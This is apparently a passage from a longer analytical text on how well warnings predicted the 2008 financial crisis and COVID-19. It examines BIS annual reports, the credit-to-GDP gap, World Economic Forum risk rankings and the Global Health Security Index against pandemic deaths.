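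Their explanation depends on two changes, each beneficial on its own. Governments had deregulated finance, so lenders could expand credit quickly when they felt optimistic. Central banks had become good at controlling inflation and tended to raise interest rates only when they expected prices of goods and services to rise, so a credit boom without inflation did not prompt them to act. In such a boom, households and firms borrow against houses and shares, which pushes up the price of those assets, and the higher prices then serve as security for more loans. Borio and White called an economy's capacity to let this continue its "elasticity". In their account, a more elastic economy eventually suffers a larger reversal.

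Borio and White showed that growth in Japan, the Nordic countries and several East Asian economies had been fast and rather steady for years before their banking crises. On their interpretation, calm is poor evidence of safety, whereas IMF staff took years of steady growth as a sign that the banks were sound. Borio and White said their interpretation deserved further study and did not present it as fully tested. Borio and Lowe (2003), in *Monetary Policy*, concluded that central banks might sometimes need to restrain a boom even when it posed no immediate threat of higher inflation.

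### What the annual reports said

As early as June 2003, BIS economists wrote in *VIII. Conclusion*, the last chapter of that year's report, that mortgage lenders might neglect to check borrowers if they assumed they could pass bad loans to someone else. Many people believed that selling loans on made the system safer because losses would be spread widely and would fall on those best able to bear them. The economists wrote that there was "very little hard evidence" for either claim about the losses.

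The BIS returned to the point in June 2007, two months before banks began to have trouble borrowing from one another. In *I. Introduction*, the opening chapter of that year's report, it asked what would happen if lenders saw no need to be careful and the final buyers of their loans lacked the skill or information to manage the risk. American borrowers with weak credit had been keeping up their mortgage payments by refinancing as house prices rose, and many could now lose their homes.

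The concluding chapter of the same report took the argument from the borrowers to the banks. Assuming that the big banks had managed to spread the risk, the BIS economists asked who held it now. "The honest answer is that we do not know," they wrote. They listed several ways in which the banks might still lose money:

- A bank that made loans in order to sell them could be left with a stock of falling assets if buyers disappeared.
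- Banks might have kept more of the credit risk than they intended.
- Credit ratings on the new securities reflected only the average expected loss, and ignored an unusually high chance of extreme losses.
- Banks' estimates of what they could lose in the markets had stayed constant although markets had become much calmer.

The last item is easy to miss. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of securities whose value can fall by 2% on a bad day, a loss of $200 million. If markets calm down and a bad day now means a fall of 1%, the bank should be risking $100 million. If it still reports $200 million, it has probably doubled its holdings to $20 billion, but a risk manager who watches only the reported figure will see no change. When the 2% falls return, the bank will lose $400 million on a bad day.

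The BIS also tracked how many indicators were out of line at once. In the *VIII. Conclusion* of June 2005, its economists noted that interest rates after inflation were around zero in many rich countries, household debt was at a record and house prices in many countries had never been higher. They admitted that it would be hard to get people to agree that the world had "imminent 'problems'", so they spoke of "exposures" instead. This was an assessment of vulnerability, much like the kind the IMF economists Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa later recommended. The BIS economists also asked whether governments needed a permanent framework for preventing such build-ups, but admitted that such a framework would be difficult to formalize without a clear benchmark for when credit or asset prices were too high.

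In June 2006 the BIS economists listed possible triggers for a crisis. One was that a big company deeply involved in finance might suddenly collapse or seek protection from its creditors, much as Lehman Brothers did two years later. But they also listed higher interest rates and new trade barriers, and observed that the triggers of most recent crises had been almost entirely unexpected.

### How much of a warning was it?

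The same BIS reports also contain a good deal of reassurance, so these passages alone exaggerate how well the BIS predicted the crisis. A central banker who wanted reassurance could have quoted the BIS almost as easily as the IMF. In 2006 BIS economists wrote that the likelihood of such problems "remains low" and that the consensus forecast of continued strong growth without inflation was "still the best bet". The BIS's *Conclusion* (2006), its online summary of that chapter, opens with that forecast. In the 2007 report, the chapter on the financial sector describes banks as generally stronger than at similar points in earlier cycles and well placed to withstand likely strains, but the next chapter raises the question of whether those banks had unknowingly kept the risks they thought they had sold.

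Some of the hedging was deliberate. The BIS economists thought the crisis unlikely in any given year but expensive enough to prepare for, and in 2006 they saw nothing inconsistent in "expecting the best but planning for the worst". A presidential advisory board recommended a similar method to American intelligence agencies after the war scare of 1983. The preparations the economists suggested were fairly cheap. Governments could agree in advance on how to share the cost of rescuing a bank that operated in several countries, and could set up a legal shell ready to take over a failed bank's vital functions. Banks could use their stress tests to examine what would happen if every other bank reacted to a shock in the same way.

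However, the economists never attached a probability to the danger. They argued in 2007 that the world was too uncertain to calculate probabilities, and that nobody could combine all their concerns into a prediction. That may be true, but without probabilities readers cannot tell a 2% risk from a 20% one or check the BIS's calibration.

The BIS also worried about many different risks. Its main concern in 2003 was weak demand and possible deflation, and it described most other financial vulnerabilities as less worrying. In 2007 it listed four concerns: rising inflation, a deeper American slowdown, a disruptive fall in the dollar and overpriced assets. Like the IMF, it feared that foreign investors would lose confidence in the dollar, but they turned to it for safety during the crisis. Unlike the IMF, it treated easy credit as the common cause of these dangers, so its economists looked at lenders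 and borrowers, where the crisis began, as well as at trade.

The record is weakest on timing. White told Cardona (2025), in *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview*, that the crisis left BIS staff "totally unsurprised", because they had been saying for a decade or more that the system was becoming dangerously exposed. He was surprised that Lehman was at the center of it, but compared the system to an overfilled balloon, which is bound to burst at a point nobody can predict. That is a reasonable defense for missing the trigger, but a warning repeated for ten years can't show that the tenth year is more dangerous than the first. If a warning counts as correct only when a crisis follows within three years, those of 2005 to 2007 were correct and some of the earlier ones were false alarms, although the collapse of technology shares in 2000 may justify a few of them.

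White does not think the danger ended in 2008. He told Cardona that central banks avoided the worst by creating money, and so "the big one is still out there". Nobody can refute this forecast until the debts have shrunk, and it could be several decades old by then. According to his website's summary, the Financial Times editorial *What Kevin Warsh can learn from Alan Greenspan* (June 2026) mentioned his pre-crisis warnings favorably. Such praise is deserved, but it comes from people who already know which of his warnings came true.

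Even with these qualifications, the BIS described the mechanism better than the IMF, which assured its members that selling loans on was spreading the risk. BIS economists saw that the practice might weaken lending standards, and they said plainly that nobody knew where the risk had gone.

### Why central banks did not act

The central bankers who set interest rates regularly came to the BIS's meetings, but they preferred to listen to Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, according to *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear*, a profile of White (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009). *Monetary policy* (Issing, 2024) gives the fullest account of why. Otmar Issing, who sat on the executive board of the European Central Bank before the crisis, recalls Greenspan telling an audience in 2002 that markets in securitized loans and other complex instruments had made the financial system more flexible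 and resilient. Greenspan was the world's most eminent central banker, so his view was bound to carry weight. Issing suspects it also encouraged investors to borrow more, since they could infer that the Federal Reserve would rescue them.

The disagreement became known as "clean versus lean". White wanted central banks to lean against a credit boom, using both interest rates and regulation. The prevailing view was that they could not reliably identify a bubble, and should clean up after it burst by cutting interest rates. In support of cleaning up, the economists Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis noted at Jackson Hole in 2005 that the bursting of the technology bubble had destroyed about $8 trillion of wealth, yet the recession was tiny and no sizeable bank failed. They asked why a strategy that had worked after such an enormous bubble would not work after smaller ones. The British Academy's *The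 Global Financial Crisis*, which examined why so few people saw the crash coming, finds that this experience strengthened the belief that governments could repair the damage afterwards.

But it was only one case, and a poor guide to the next, because the technology bubble was in shares. When a share price falls, the owner is poorer, but a homeowner whose house loses value still owes the full mortgage, and the lender may not get it back. The BIS economists had made the general point in 2005 that prices can fall while the face value of debts stays fixed. In 2007 they added Japan as a counterexample. It had cut interest rates very sharply after its property and share bubble burst in the early 1990s, yet its economy remained weak for about 15 years.

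Leaning had difficulties too, as the BIS acknowledged in the same chapter. A central bank has to judge when a boom has become dangerous and how far to raise rates, and it may harm parts of the economy that are not booming. In a small country, higher rates can attract foreign money, which makes credit easier instead of tighter. This had recently happened in New Zealand and Thailand. The BIS proposed acting only when credit, asset prices and spending patterns all looked abnormal at once, which should happen less often and be easier to recognize than a bubble in one market.

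Issing reports that almost all the studies he knows conclude that tighter monetary policy could not have prevented the crisis and would have reduced growth and employment too much. He disagrees, partly because the studies assume a late, sharp rise in rates. A small early rise might have discouraged firms from borrowing heavily for short periods to buy long-term assets, because their profit depends on a narrow gap between the interest rate they pay and the rate they earn. The question remains unsettled. If the majority is right, central bankers did less harm by ignoring the advice on interest rates than White's admirers suppose, although that would not excuse their neglect of the less disruptive preparations.

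Regulators could also have acted without touching interest rates. VoxEU's summary of a 2014 study of the Federal Reserve lists Borio and White, along with Rajan and the investor Warren Buffett, among those whose warnings went unheeded. In July 2008 The Financial Express' *Lessons to be learnt from the financial crisis* explained the regulatory side of the BIS's case, which was that supervisors who check banks one at a time can miss that many banks are exposed to the same shock. A month earlier, in *VIII. Conclusion* to the last report under White, BIS economists had called the market turmoil unprecedented since the Second World War and blamed the interaction of financial innovation, lax governance and years of easy money.

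### Turning the theory into a number

The BIS reports lacked a threshold for action. Borio's research supplied one. The credit-to-GDP gap compares a country's credit with its own past:

Gap = (credit to households and firms ÷ annual GDP × 100) − long-run trend of that ratio

Suppose that a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces, is $1,000 billion, and its households and non-financial firms owe $1,500 billion. The ratio of debt to GDP is 150%. If the ratio's long-run trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Comparing the ratio with its trend matters because rich countries with developed financial systems can have high ratios for decades without trouble. Borio and his colleagues were worried about credit growing much faster than the economy for several years.

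After the crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation and meets at the BIS, made the gap a guide for a new safeguard. Under its 2010 *Guidance for National Authorities Operating the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, regulators can require banks to build up extra capital in a boom and let them use it in a bust. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. The guide starts at zero when the gap is 2 points and rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10. (Risk-weighting counts safe assets for less than risky ones.) Between those limits:

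Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

An invented country might go through the following cycle:

| Stage | Credit/GDP | Trend | Gap | Guide buffer | Extra capital for a bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boom | 150% | 144% | 6 | 1.25% | $5 billion |
| Peak | 160% | 147% | 13 | 2.5% | $10 billion |
| After the bust | 135% | 146% | −11 | 0% | none |

The last row shows a weakness in the guide, because the boom has pulled up the trend. If the trend then stayed at 146%, credit could grow by 13 percentage points of GDP before the guide called for any capital. The trend is also hard to estimate in real time. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend. BIS researchers replied that the gap should be judged by whether the figure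 calculated at the time gives useful warnings, whatever later estimates show. That is the right test for a barometer, although a regulator may find it hard to defend a costly requirement based on a number that will probably change.

The gap also covers only domestic credit, so it could not have detected the risk to German and Swiss banks, which lost heavily on American mortgages without a comparable lending boom at home. Partly for such reasons, the Basel Committee told regulators to treat the formula as a starting point and use their judgment. The safeguard therefore depends on the same officials who had to be persuaded before 2008, but they now have to explain themselves when the gap is high.

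### Did statistics do better than judgment?

Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo found that one statistical model beat rating agencies and analysts, while two others did poorly. Their test predates 2008 and concerns currencies, so it doesn't show that a model would have judged the risk in the banks better than White did.

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009), the economists Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel measured how badly each of 107 countries suffered, combining changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates during 2008. They then tested whether the damage was linked to more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including rises in property prices, foreign deficits and the quality of regulation. Most of the popular explanations had no reliable link with the damage. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early-warning systems deserve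 skepticism, because such systems have to predict when a crisis will happen as well as where, and even in hindsight the tests had failed to explain where.

Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos were more hopeful in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?* They used other measures of harm, including industrial production and whether a country had turned to the IMF for a loan. Countries that held larger foreign-currency reserves in 2007 consistently suffered less. This fits older research on currency crises and gives governments something to act on. But reserves mainly protect a country against a shock from abroad, and knowing their size would not have helped anyone predict that the shock would come from American housing.

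Rose and Spiegel's result is also less damaging to the BIS than it seems. They deliberately left out the spread of trouble from one country to another, and in 2008 many countries suffered because their customers or lenders were in trouble. Even a country with modest debts could have a deep recession if it had a large export industry. A comparison between countries in a single crisis also can't test White's claim that the whole system had become fragile, since he never claimed to know where the crisis would break out.

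A statistical indicator makes its makers more accountable than prose does, because others can count its misses and false alarms. In this case, the same small group of economists produced both the indicator and the prose, working from the same theory. Anyone watching only the credit gap would have learned that debt was growing unusually fast, but not that banks had lost track of who would bear the losses.

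### The World Economic Forum's list

The World Economic Forum, which organizes the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, has published a report on global risks each January since 2006. In the early editions, a fairly small group of experts and partner companies judged how likely each risk was and how much harm it would do. The Forum later switched to a large survey. For the 2020 edition, more than 750 people from business, government, universities and other organizations scored 30 risks from 1 to 5, once for likelihood over the next ten years and once for impact. The Forum averaged the scores and ranked the risks.

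A collapse in asset prices and the spread of infectious disease ranked as follows:

| Edition (January) | Asset-price collapse: likelihood | Asset-price collapse: impact | Infectious disease: likelihood | Infectious disease: impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5th | 1st | outside top five | 4th |
| 2008 | 1st | 1st | outside top five | 5th |
| 2009–2010 | 1st | 1st | outside top five | outside top five |
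| 2011–2014 | outside top five | 4th in 2011, then outside top five | outside top five | outside top five |
| 2015 | outside top five | outside top five | outside top five | 2nd |
| 2016–2019 | outside top five | outside top five | outside top five | outside top five |
| 2020 | 10th | outside top ten | outside top ten | 10th |

The 2007 edition ranked a crash in asset prices as the most expensive risk seven months before the trouble between banks began, at a time when the IMF saw little to fear. This is less impressive than it first appears, because the experts were choosing among only 23 risks and a crash in asset prices is an obvious candidate for the most expensive. They also thought four other risks were more likely, including an oil price shock and a sharp slowdown in China. The crash rose to first place for likelihood in January 2008, but credit markets had already been in trouble for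 five months, so the ranking described current events. It was still first in 2009 and 2010, after the collapse had happened.

The disease rankings follow the news in the same way. Pandemics ranked near the top for impact in 2007 and 2008, when governments were worried about bird flu. They returned to the top five in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and dropped out again a year later. In January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, infectious disease ranked first for impact. The biology of new viruses had not changed much between those dates, so the respondents seem to have been reporting their current worries.

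The 2020 edition came out in mid-January, as the new coronavirus was spreading in China. Its respondents had answered the previous autumn, so it would be unfair to blame them for not knowing about the virus. Their low ranking of a pandemic for likelihood is also defensible. The world had four influenza pandemics in the century or so before 2019, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years is about a third. Extreme weather, which ranked first, is practically certain in any decade, so a pandemic belonged below it.

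The real error was in the ranking for impact, where respondents placed infectious disease below cyberattacks, natural disasters and water crises, although the influenza of 1918 had killed tens of millions of people. As with the Doomsday Clock, the Forum's written analysis was more useful than its headline result. The 2019 edition had a chapter on biological risks, and the 2020 edition discussed how poorly prepared health systems were for an epidemic.

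A government could not have learned from any of these rankings that a danger was near. An average likelihood score of 3.5 out of 5 does not correspond to a fixed probability, and a ten-year horizon gives no reason to act this year instead of next. With 30 risks on the form, at least one will happen in most years, and the Forum can then say it had named the danger. Naming a danger has some value, since it may prompt an official to ask whether a plan exists. The BIS was considerably more useful to its readers, because they could examine its reasoning about mortgages and look for the missing information.

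In 2022 the Forum stopped ranking risks by likelihood, and it now asks mainly how severe each one would be over two and ten years. It also asks which risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in the current year, and that deadline makes the answers easier to check than the old rankings. In the 2026 edition, 18% of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons. The 18% is a share of votes, not the probability of a crisis.

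## The Global Health Security Index and deaths from COVID-19

On 24 October 2019, about ten weeks before China reported its first cluster of COVID-19 cases, a group of American and British organizations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could handle an epidemic. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Both later reported some of the highest COVID-19 death counts in the world, and critics concluded that the index had failed. Researchers later corrected the death figures and found that better-prepared countries had lost fewer people than their age structure would suggest, but this result depends on which estimates of deaths are used.

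The index measures readiness, so it could not have shown that a pandemic was near. The World Health Organization (WHO) was responsible for warning of an actual outbreak. A fairer test of the index is whether countries with high scores coped better once the virus arrived, though some public health researchers reject that test too.

### How the index works

Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues (2019), in *Global Health Security Index*, set out the method. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security led the project, and the Economist Intelligence Unit collected the data. They proceeded roughly as follows:

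1. With advice from a panel of 21 experts from 13 countries, they wrote 140 questions in six categories. Wherever possible the answer was yes or no, to leave researchers less room for opinion.
2. About 110 researchers and reviewers spent more than 15,000 hours answering the questions from public sources. A country got no credit for a plan it had kept secret.
3. They sent each government its scores on the 96 qualitative questions and invited corrections. Sixteen governments replied.
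4. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and combined the categories, using weights that came from the panel's deliberations.

Expert judgment therefore mattered mainly in the choice of questions and weights. The rounded weights below reproduce the published totals closely:

| Category | Weight | World average | United States (rank) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preventing the emergence or release of pathogens | 16% | 34.8 | 83.1 (1st) |
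| Early detection and reporting | 19% | 41.9 | 98.2 (1st) |
| Rapid response | 19% | 38.4 | 79.7 (2nd) |
| Health system | 17% | 26.4 | 73.8 (1st) |
| Commitments to international norms | 16% | 48.5 | 85.3 (1st) |
| Risk environment (a higher score means less risk) | 13% | 55.0 | 78.2 (19th) |
| Overall | 100% | 40.2 | 83.5 (1st) |

The risk environment category covers factors such as political stability, government effectiveness and public confidence in government. It had the smallest weight and was the only category in which the United States did not rank first or second.

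The United Kingdom (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5), Canada (75.3) and Thailand (73.2) ranked next after the United States. China ranked 51st with 48.2. Only 13 countries reached the top tier, which began at 66.7.

The report's main finding was that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic, though a reader who saw only the ranking would have thought the United States was well prepared. Fewer than 5% of countries required a test of their emergency operations center at least once a year, and 89% had no demonstrable system for dispensing medicines and vaccines in an emergency. Cameron and colleagues also named fast-moving, deadly respiratory diseases among the threats for which the world was unready. The report described these weaknesses correctly, but ten weeks was far too short a time to fix them.

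The index's official counterpart is the Joint External Evaluation, which WHO launched after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. It is a voluntary review of whether a country has the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement. More than a hundred countries have undergone one. The index covers every country, whether or not its government agrees, and adds subjects such as medical care and political risk. It also gives credit to countries that have completed a Joint External Evaluation, so the two measures are not entirely independent.

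### A test on other diseases

In 2020, Boyd, Wilson and Nelson published the first check on the index, *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019*. They compared the scores with several outside measures, including deaths from communicable diseases in general. The index ranked countries in much the same order as the Joint External Evaluation, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The index is therefore consistent with a similar instrument, but both could be wrong in the same way.

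The index's correlation with deaths from communicable diseases was more informative, at −0.56. Countries with higher scores had fewer such deaths, even after Boyd and colleagues controlled for several other national characteristics. A score 10 points higher was associated with a 4.8% lower proportion of deaths from these diseases. Countries that the SARS outbreak had reached scored 8.2 points higher than similar countries it had missed, which suggests that the index reflects real investment.

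However, a health service that can treat familiar infections may struggle with a new virus. Most deaths from communicable disease occur in poor countries with young populations, whereas COVID-19 mainly killed old people. Boyd and colleagues warned that the index did not include everything that matters for health security.

### Why high scores first went with more deaths

About six months into the pandemic, Think Global Health, an American website, published an analysis of the COVID-19 deaths that countries reported in the 50 days after their first death. Countries with higher scores on either the index or the Joint External Evaluation tended to have higher death rates, not lower, even after adjustment for age. Vietnam, which ranked 50th on the index and 59th on the Joint External Evaluation, was among the most successful at containing the virus.

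The pattern persisted in reported figures for years. Alhassan, Nketiah-Amponsah and colleagues (2023), in *Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity*, found that each additional point on the index was associated with about 1,400 more reported deaths. Because that figure is a national total rather than a rate, it is hard to compare large countries with small ones. Each point was also associated with about 0.6 more fully vaccinated people per 100, so the scores were related to at least one useful outcome.

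Reported deaths are a poor basis for such comparisons because a country has to detect a death from COVID-19 before it can report it. One of the things the index rewards is the ability to detect disease. Rich countries also tend to have both higher scores and older populations. Together, these two facts can reverse a correlation, as in this invented example of two countries with 10 million people each:

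| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Index score | 75 | 35 |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| True COVID-19 deaths | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Share of those deaths reported | 90% | 10% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 162 | 13 |
| True deaths per 100,000 people | 180 | 132 |
| Deaths expected from its age structure | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| True deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.50 |

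The expected deaths are the number of people who would die if the disease killed 1% of those aged 65 or over and 0.05% of everyone else. For Country A, that is 1% of 2 million people plus 0.05% of 8 million, or 24,000.

Judged by reported deaths, Country A, the better-prepared country, seems to have done about twelve times worse than Country B. Counting all deaths reduces the gap to 36%, and adjusting for age reverses it, making Country B's death rate twice Country A's. A reporting rate of 10% is realistic for some countries. Postmortem tests in Zambia suggested that actual COVID-19 deaths were about ten times the reported number.

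But under-reporting can't be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appeared among US states, which differ much less than countries in how well they count deaths. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, compared two American preparedness indices with deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In the first of three periods in 2020, states that scored higher on either index reported higher death rates. In the second period, a higher score on one of the indices went with lower excess mortality. Some well-prepared states have big cities and busy airports, so the virus may have reached them first, before anyone had learned how to treat the disease.

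### The study that reversed the result

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied both corrections to 183 countries. To avoid relying on reported COVID-19 deaths, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal years. The figures for 2020 and 2021 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. They then calculated a comparative mortality ratio for each country:

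Ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all age groups (American COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as it would have with American death rates at every age. The ratios were nearly identical when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the United States with each of 21 other countries as the reference.

Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between scores and excess deaths was slightly positive, at +0.11, and could easily have been chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. The relationship remained after an adjustment for national income, which might have affected deaths in ways unrelated to preparedness. Each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. At that rate, a country scoring 20 points higher would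 have a ratio about 0.84 lower, a large difference given the world average of 1.79.

A correlation of −0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation between countries unexplained (1 − 0.39²). The United States was a marked exception, ranking first on the index but having only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. To explain this, Ledesma and colleagues point to conflicting state policies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

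Of the index's categories, risk environment had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio, at −0.59, although it had the smallest weight in the 2019 total. Within that category, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60. The health system category had no reliable relationship with the ratio after adjustment for income and for the large number of statistical tests. Neither did the indicator for whether countries had rehearsed their response plans, even though Cameron and colleagues had made it a founding principle that a country must exercise its capacities for them to work in a crisis. Few countries rehearse, so there may have been too little variation to detect a relationship.

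There are two reasons for caution about the study. Four of its eight authors had either co-led the index or served on its expert panel, though this doesn't make their statistics wrong. They also published the result that damages their case most. When they replaced the institute's figures with excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared, except that the index's risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

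The estimates differ most where governments record deaths badly. For countries scoring below 40, the institute's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. All three groups use statistical models to fill the gaps. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths and miss many in poorly prepared countries. The evidence from Zambia makes this plausible, but modelers might also assume, in effect, that countries with weak institutions had more deaths. The index would then seem to predict a pattern that came from the modelers' own assumption. Nobody can settle this until more countries have reliable death registers.

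The index's makers were less cautious in public. In an article on the GHS Index website, they wrote that the "vast majority of countries" that entered the pandemic with strong capacity had lower death rates than less-prepared nations. They acknowledged that 62 countries had done better than the United States, but left out the result with the other two sets of estimates.

### Trust and preparedness

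A year earlier, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) had reached a different conclusion in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*, using estimates from the same institute. They studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and split the death rate into the infection rate and the share of infected people who died. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and population density, and fatality rates for health factors such as age, obesity and smoking. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation in fatality rates.

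Neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation had a meaningful relationship with adjusted infections or adjusted fatality. But fewer people caught the virus in countries where more people said that most people can be trusted, and in countries where more people trusted the government. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%.

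Trust between people was closely related to economic equality and low corruption, and any of these might have been the real cause. Vaccination is one plausible way trust could have helped, since Bollyky and colleagues found that richer countries with more trust also vaccinated more people. But trust is hard to build when it is needed. Ledesma and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between trust in medical advice and deaths once they had allowed for income, though they did find one between confidence in government and deaths.

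Two teams using the same institute's estimates may have disagreed about the index partly because one studied total deaths and the other studied infections and deaths per infection separately. Deaths per head equal infections per head multiplied by deaths per infection. If good preparation cut each by 10%, deaths would fall by 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and a study of total deaths might detect this when separate studies of the two parts did not. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more national characteristics than the other team. A good public health system might reduce some of these, such as smoking and obesity, so adjusting for them could hide part of its benefit.

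### Islands

Geography explains part of the mismatch between countries' index scores and their COVID-19 deaths. New Zealand ranked 35th on the 2019 index, and only 107th for detection, yet it had one of the lowest mortality ratios of any rich country. Iceland ranked 58th and also had very low mortality. Many small Pacific islands had very low scores and closed their borders before the virus could spread.

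Later work therefore analyzed 49 islands separately from 145 other countries and territories. The correlation between scores and age-adjusted excess deaths was −0.53 outside the islands, where a score 5 points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. There was no reliable relationship on the islands. Non-island countries with better scores also had somewhat better economic growth in both 2020 and 2021.

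Separating islands from other countries is sensible, because a laboratory network matters less if the virus never arrives. It also reveals a gap in the index, which included little about whether a country could keep a disease out. One indicator even gave higher scores to countries that had avoided trade and travel restrictions during earlier outbreaks. Avoiding such restrictions was standard public health policy before 2020, since governments that expect to lose trade may hide an outbreak. But there are few islands, and the death estimates behind this result come from the same institute as those in the 2023 study, so the result doesn't remove the doubt about the data.

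### What should a preparedness score predict?

Two official bodies thought the early results showed that experts had misunderstood preparedness. In 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group that WHO and the World Bank set up, wrote that "the ultimate test of preparedness is mounting an effective response". In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states asked for, called for a "fundamental reassessment" of measures of preparedness. It wanted measures that show how a country makes decisions under stress and where its coordination might break down.

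Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that death totals are the wrong test of a preparedness index. Some of their objections concern the data. They point to under-reporting, and add that a total at one date can't describe a response that succeeded in one phase and failed in another. The total also leaves out the social and economic harm caused by keeping deaths down.

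Stoto and colleagues' main objection is about the purpose of these measures, which governments and donors use to find gaps, such as a shortage of laboratories, and decide where to spend money. They argue that laboratories are necessary for a good response but don't guarantee one, because a country also needs competent leaders and a public that trusts them. Countries can't hold each other to a promise to elect good leaders, as they can with a promise to build laboratories.

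This is a good defense of the individual questions, just as a building without fire extinguishers should get them whether or not it later burns down. But it is a weaker defense of the overall score. If the capacities are necessary, few countries without them should have done well, yet Vietnam and New Zealand did well with middling scores. Researchers also need to compare scores with outcomes to find out whether the capacities help and which of the 140 questions are useful.

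Stoto and colleagues accept that outcomes can be informative when they cite the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues as evidence that the index is a good measure of resilience. That study tested each category separately, so it doesn't show how much the risk environment adds to the other five. Stoto and colleagues mistakenly say that it held those five constant when testing the risk environment.

The index's makers have changed their position. In 2019 Cameron and colleagues wrote that countries should know how prepared their neighbors are "to gauge the likelihood that an outbreak could spread", which is a prediction. In December 2021, when the second edition appeared, the makers acknowledged on the project's website (GHS Index, 2021) that some countries with high scores had responded badly, and said that the index "should not be used as a predictive model". They explained that the index can't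 show in advance how leaders will use what they have.

That is a fair limit for any inventory, but the 2019 map labeled the highest-scoring countries "most prepared", and most readers would take that to mean that those countries would cope best. Publishing the six categories without a total, or giving more weight to the quality of government, could have made the label less misleading. The extra weight would have lowered the total for the United States a little, but the total would still have been high, since 78.2 for the risk environment is a good score. No reweighting of the 2019 categories could have made the American response look predictable.

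### What the makers changed

For the 2021 edition, the index's makers compared countries' scores with excess deaths and found that several social and political factors missing from the 2019 index were related to those deaths. They added measures of such factors. According to the GHS Index website, the number of questions rose from 140 to 171, with new or revised ones on expanding testing for a new pathogen, the spread of animal diseases to people, financing, and misinformation.

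The United States again ranked first, with 75.9, down from 83.5 in the previous edition, and the world average was 38.9. Because the questions had changed, the lower American score doesn't by itself mean that the country had become less prepared. The makers also knew by then how COVID-19 had gone, so a closer match between scores and deaths would be weak evidence that the index could predict them. Ledesma and colleagues got almost the same results from both editions, which suggests that the revision changed less than the makers hoped.

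No worldwide edition has appeared since. In July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in central Africa, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Brown University and other partners published a successor for Africa alone. GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) assesses 54 countries on 190 questions. It no longer ranks countries, and one section is headed "Measuring capacities not predicting outcomes". Both changes address criticisms of the original index.

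The average African score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. The Brown University Pandemic Center's announcement, *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), described the continent as nearly 30% more prepared than five years earlier. The score did rise by 28%, but the report says that scores reflect relative performance and not absolute capacity, so the rise need not mean 28% more ability to stop an epidemic.

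Scores rose by 20 points for detection and 13 for the health system, but fell by 1.7 for the risk environment. The risk environment was the only category to decline, and the only one in which higher scores were associated with fewer COVID-19 deaths on all three sets of estimates.

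## Pandemic warnings and alarms: the World Health Organization in 2009 and 2020

On 18 September 2019, five weeks before the Global Health Security Index appeared, another group of experts warned that the world was not ready for a pandemic. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which was formed in May 2018 and pressed governments to prepare, gave this warning in its first annual report, *A World at Risk*.

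A general warning like this differs from an alarm about a particular outbreak, which only WHO can raise for the whole world. In 2009 WHO declared its highest alert over a new influenza that proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused it of exaggerating. In 2020 it declared an emergency over COVID-19 eight days after its advisers first met, and many governments then waited more than a month before taking strong measures.

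### The warning of September 2019

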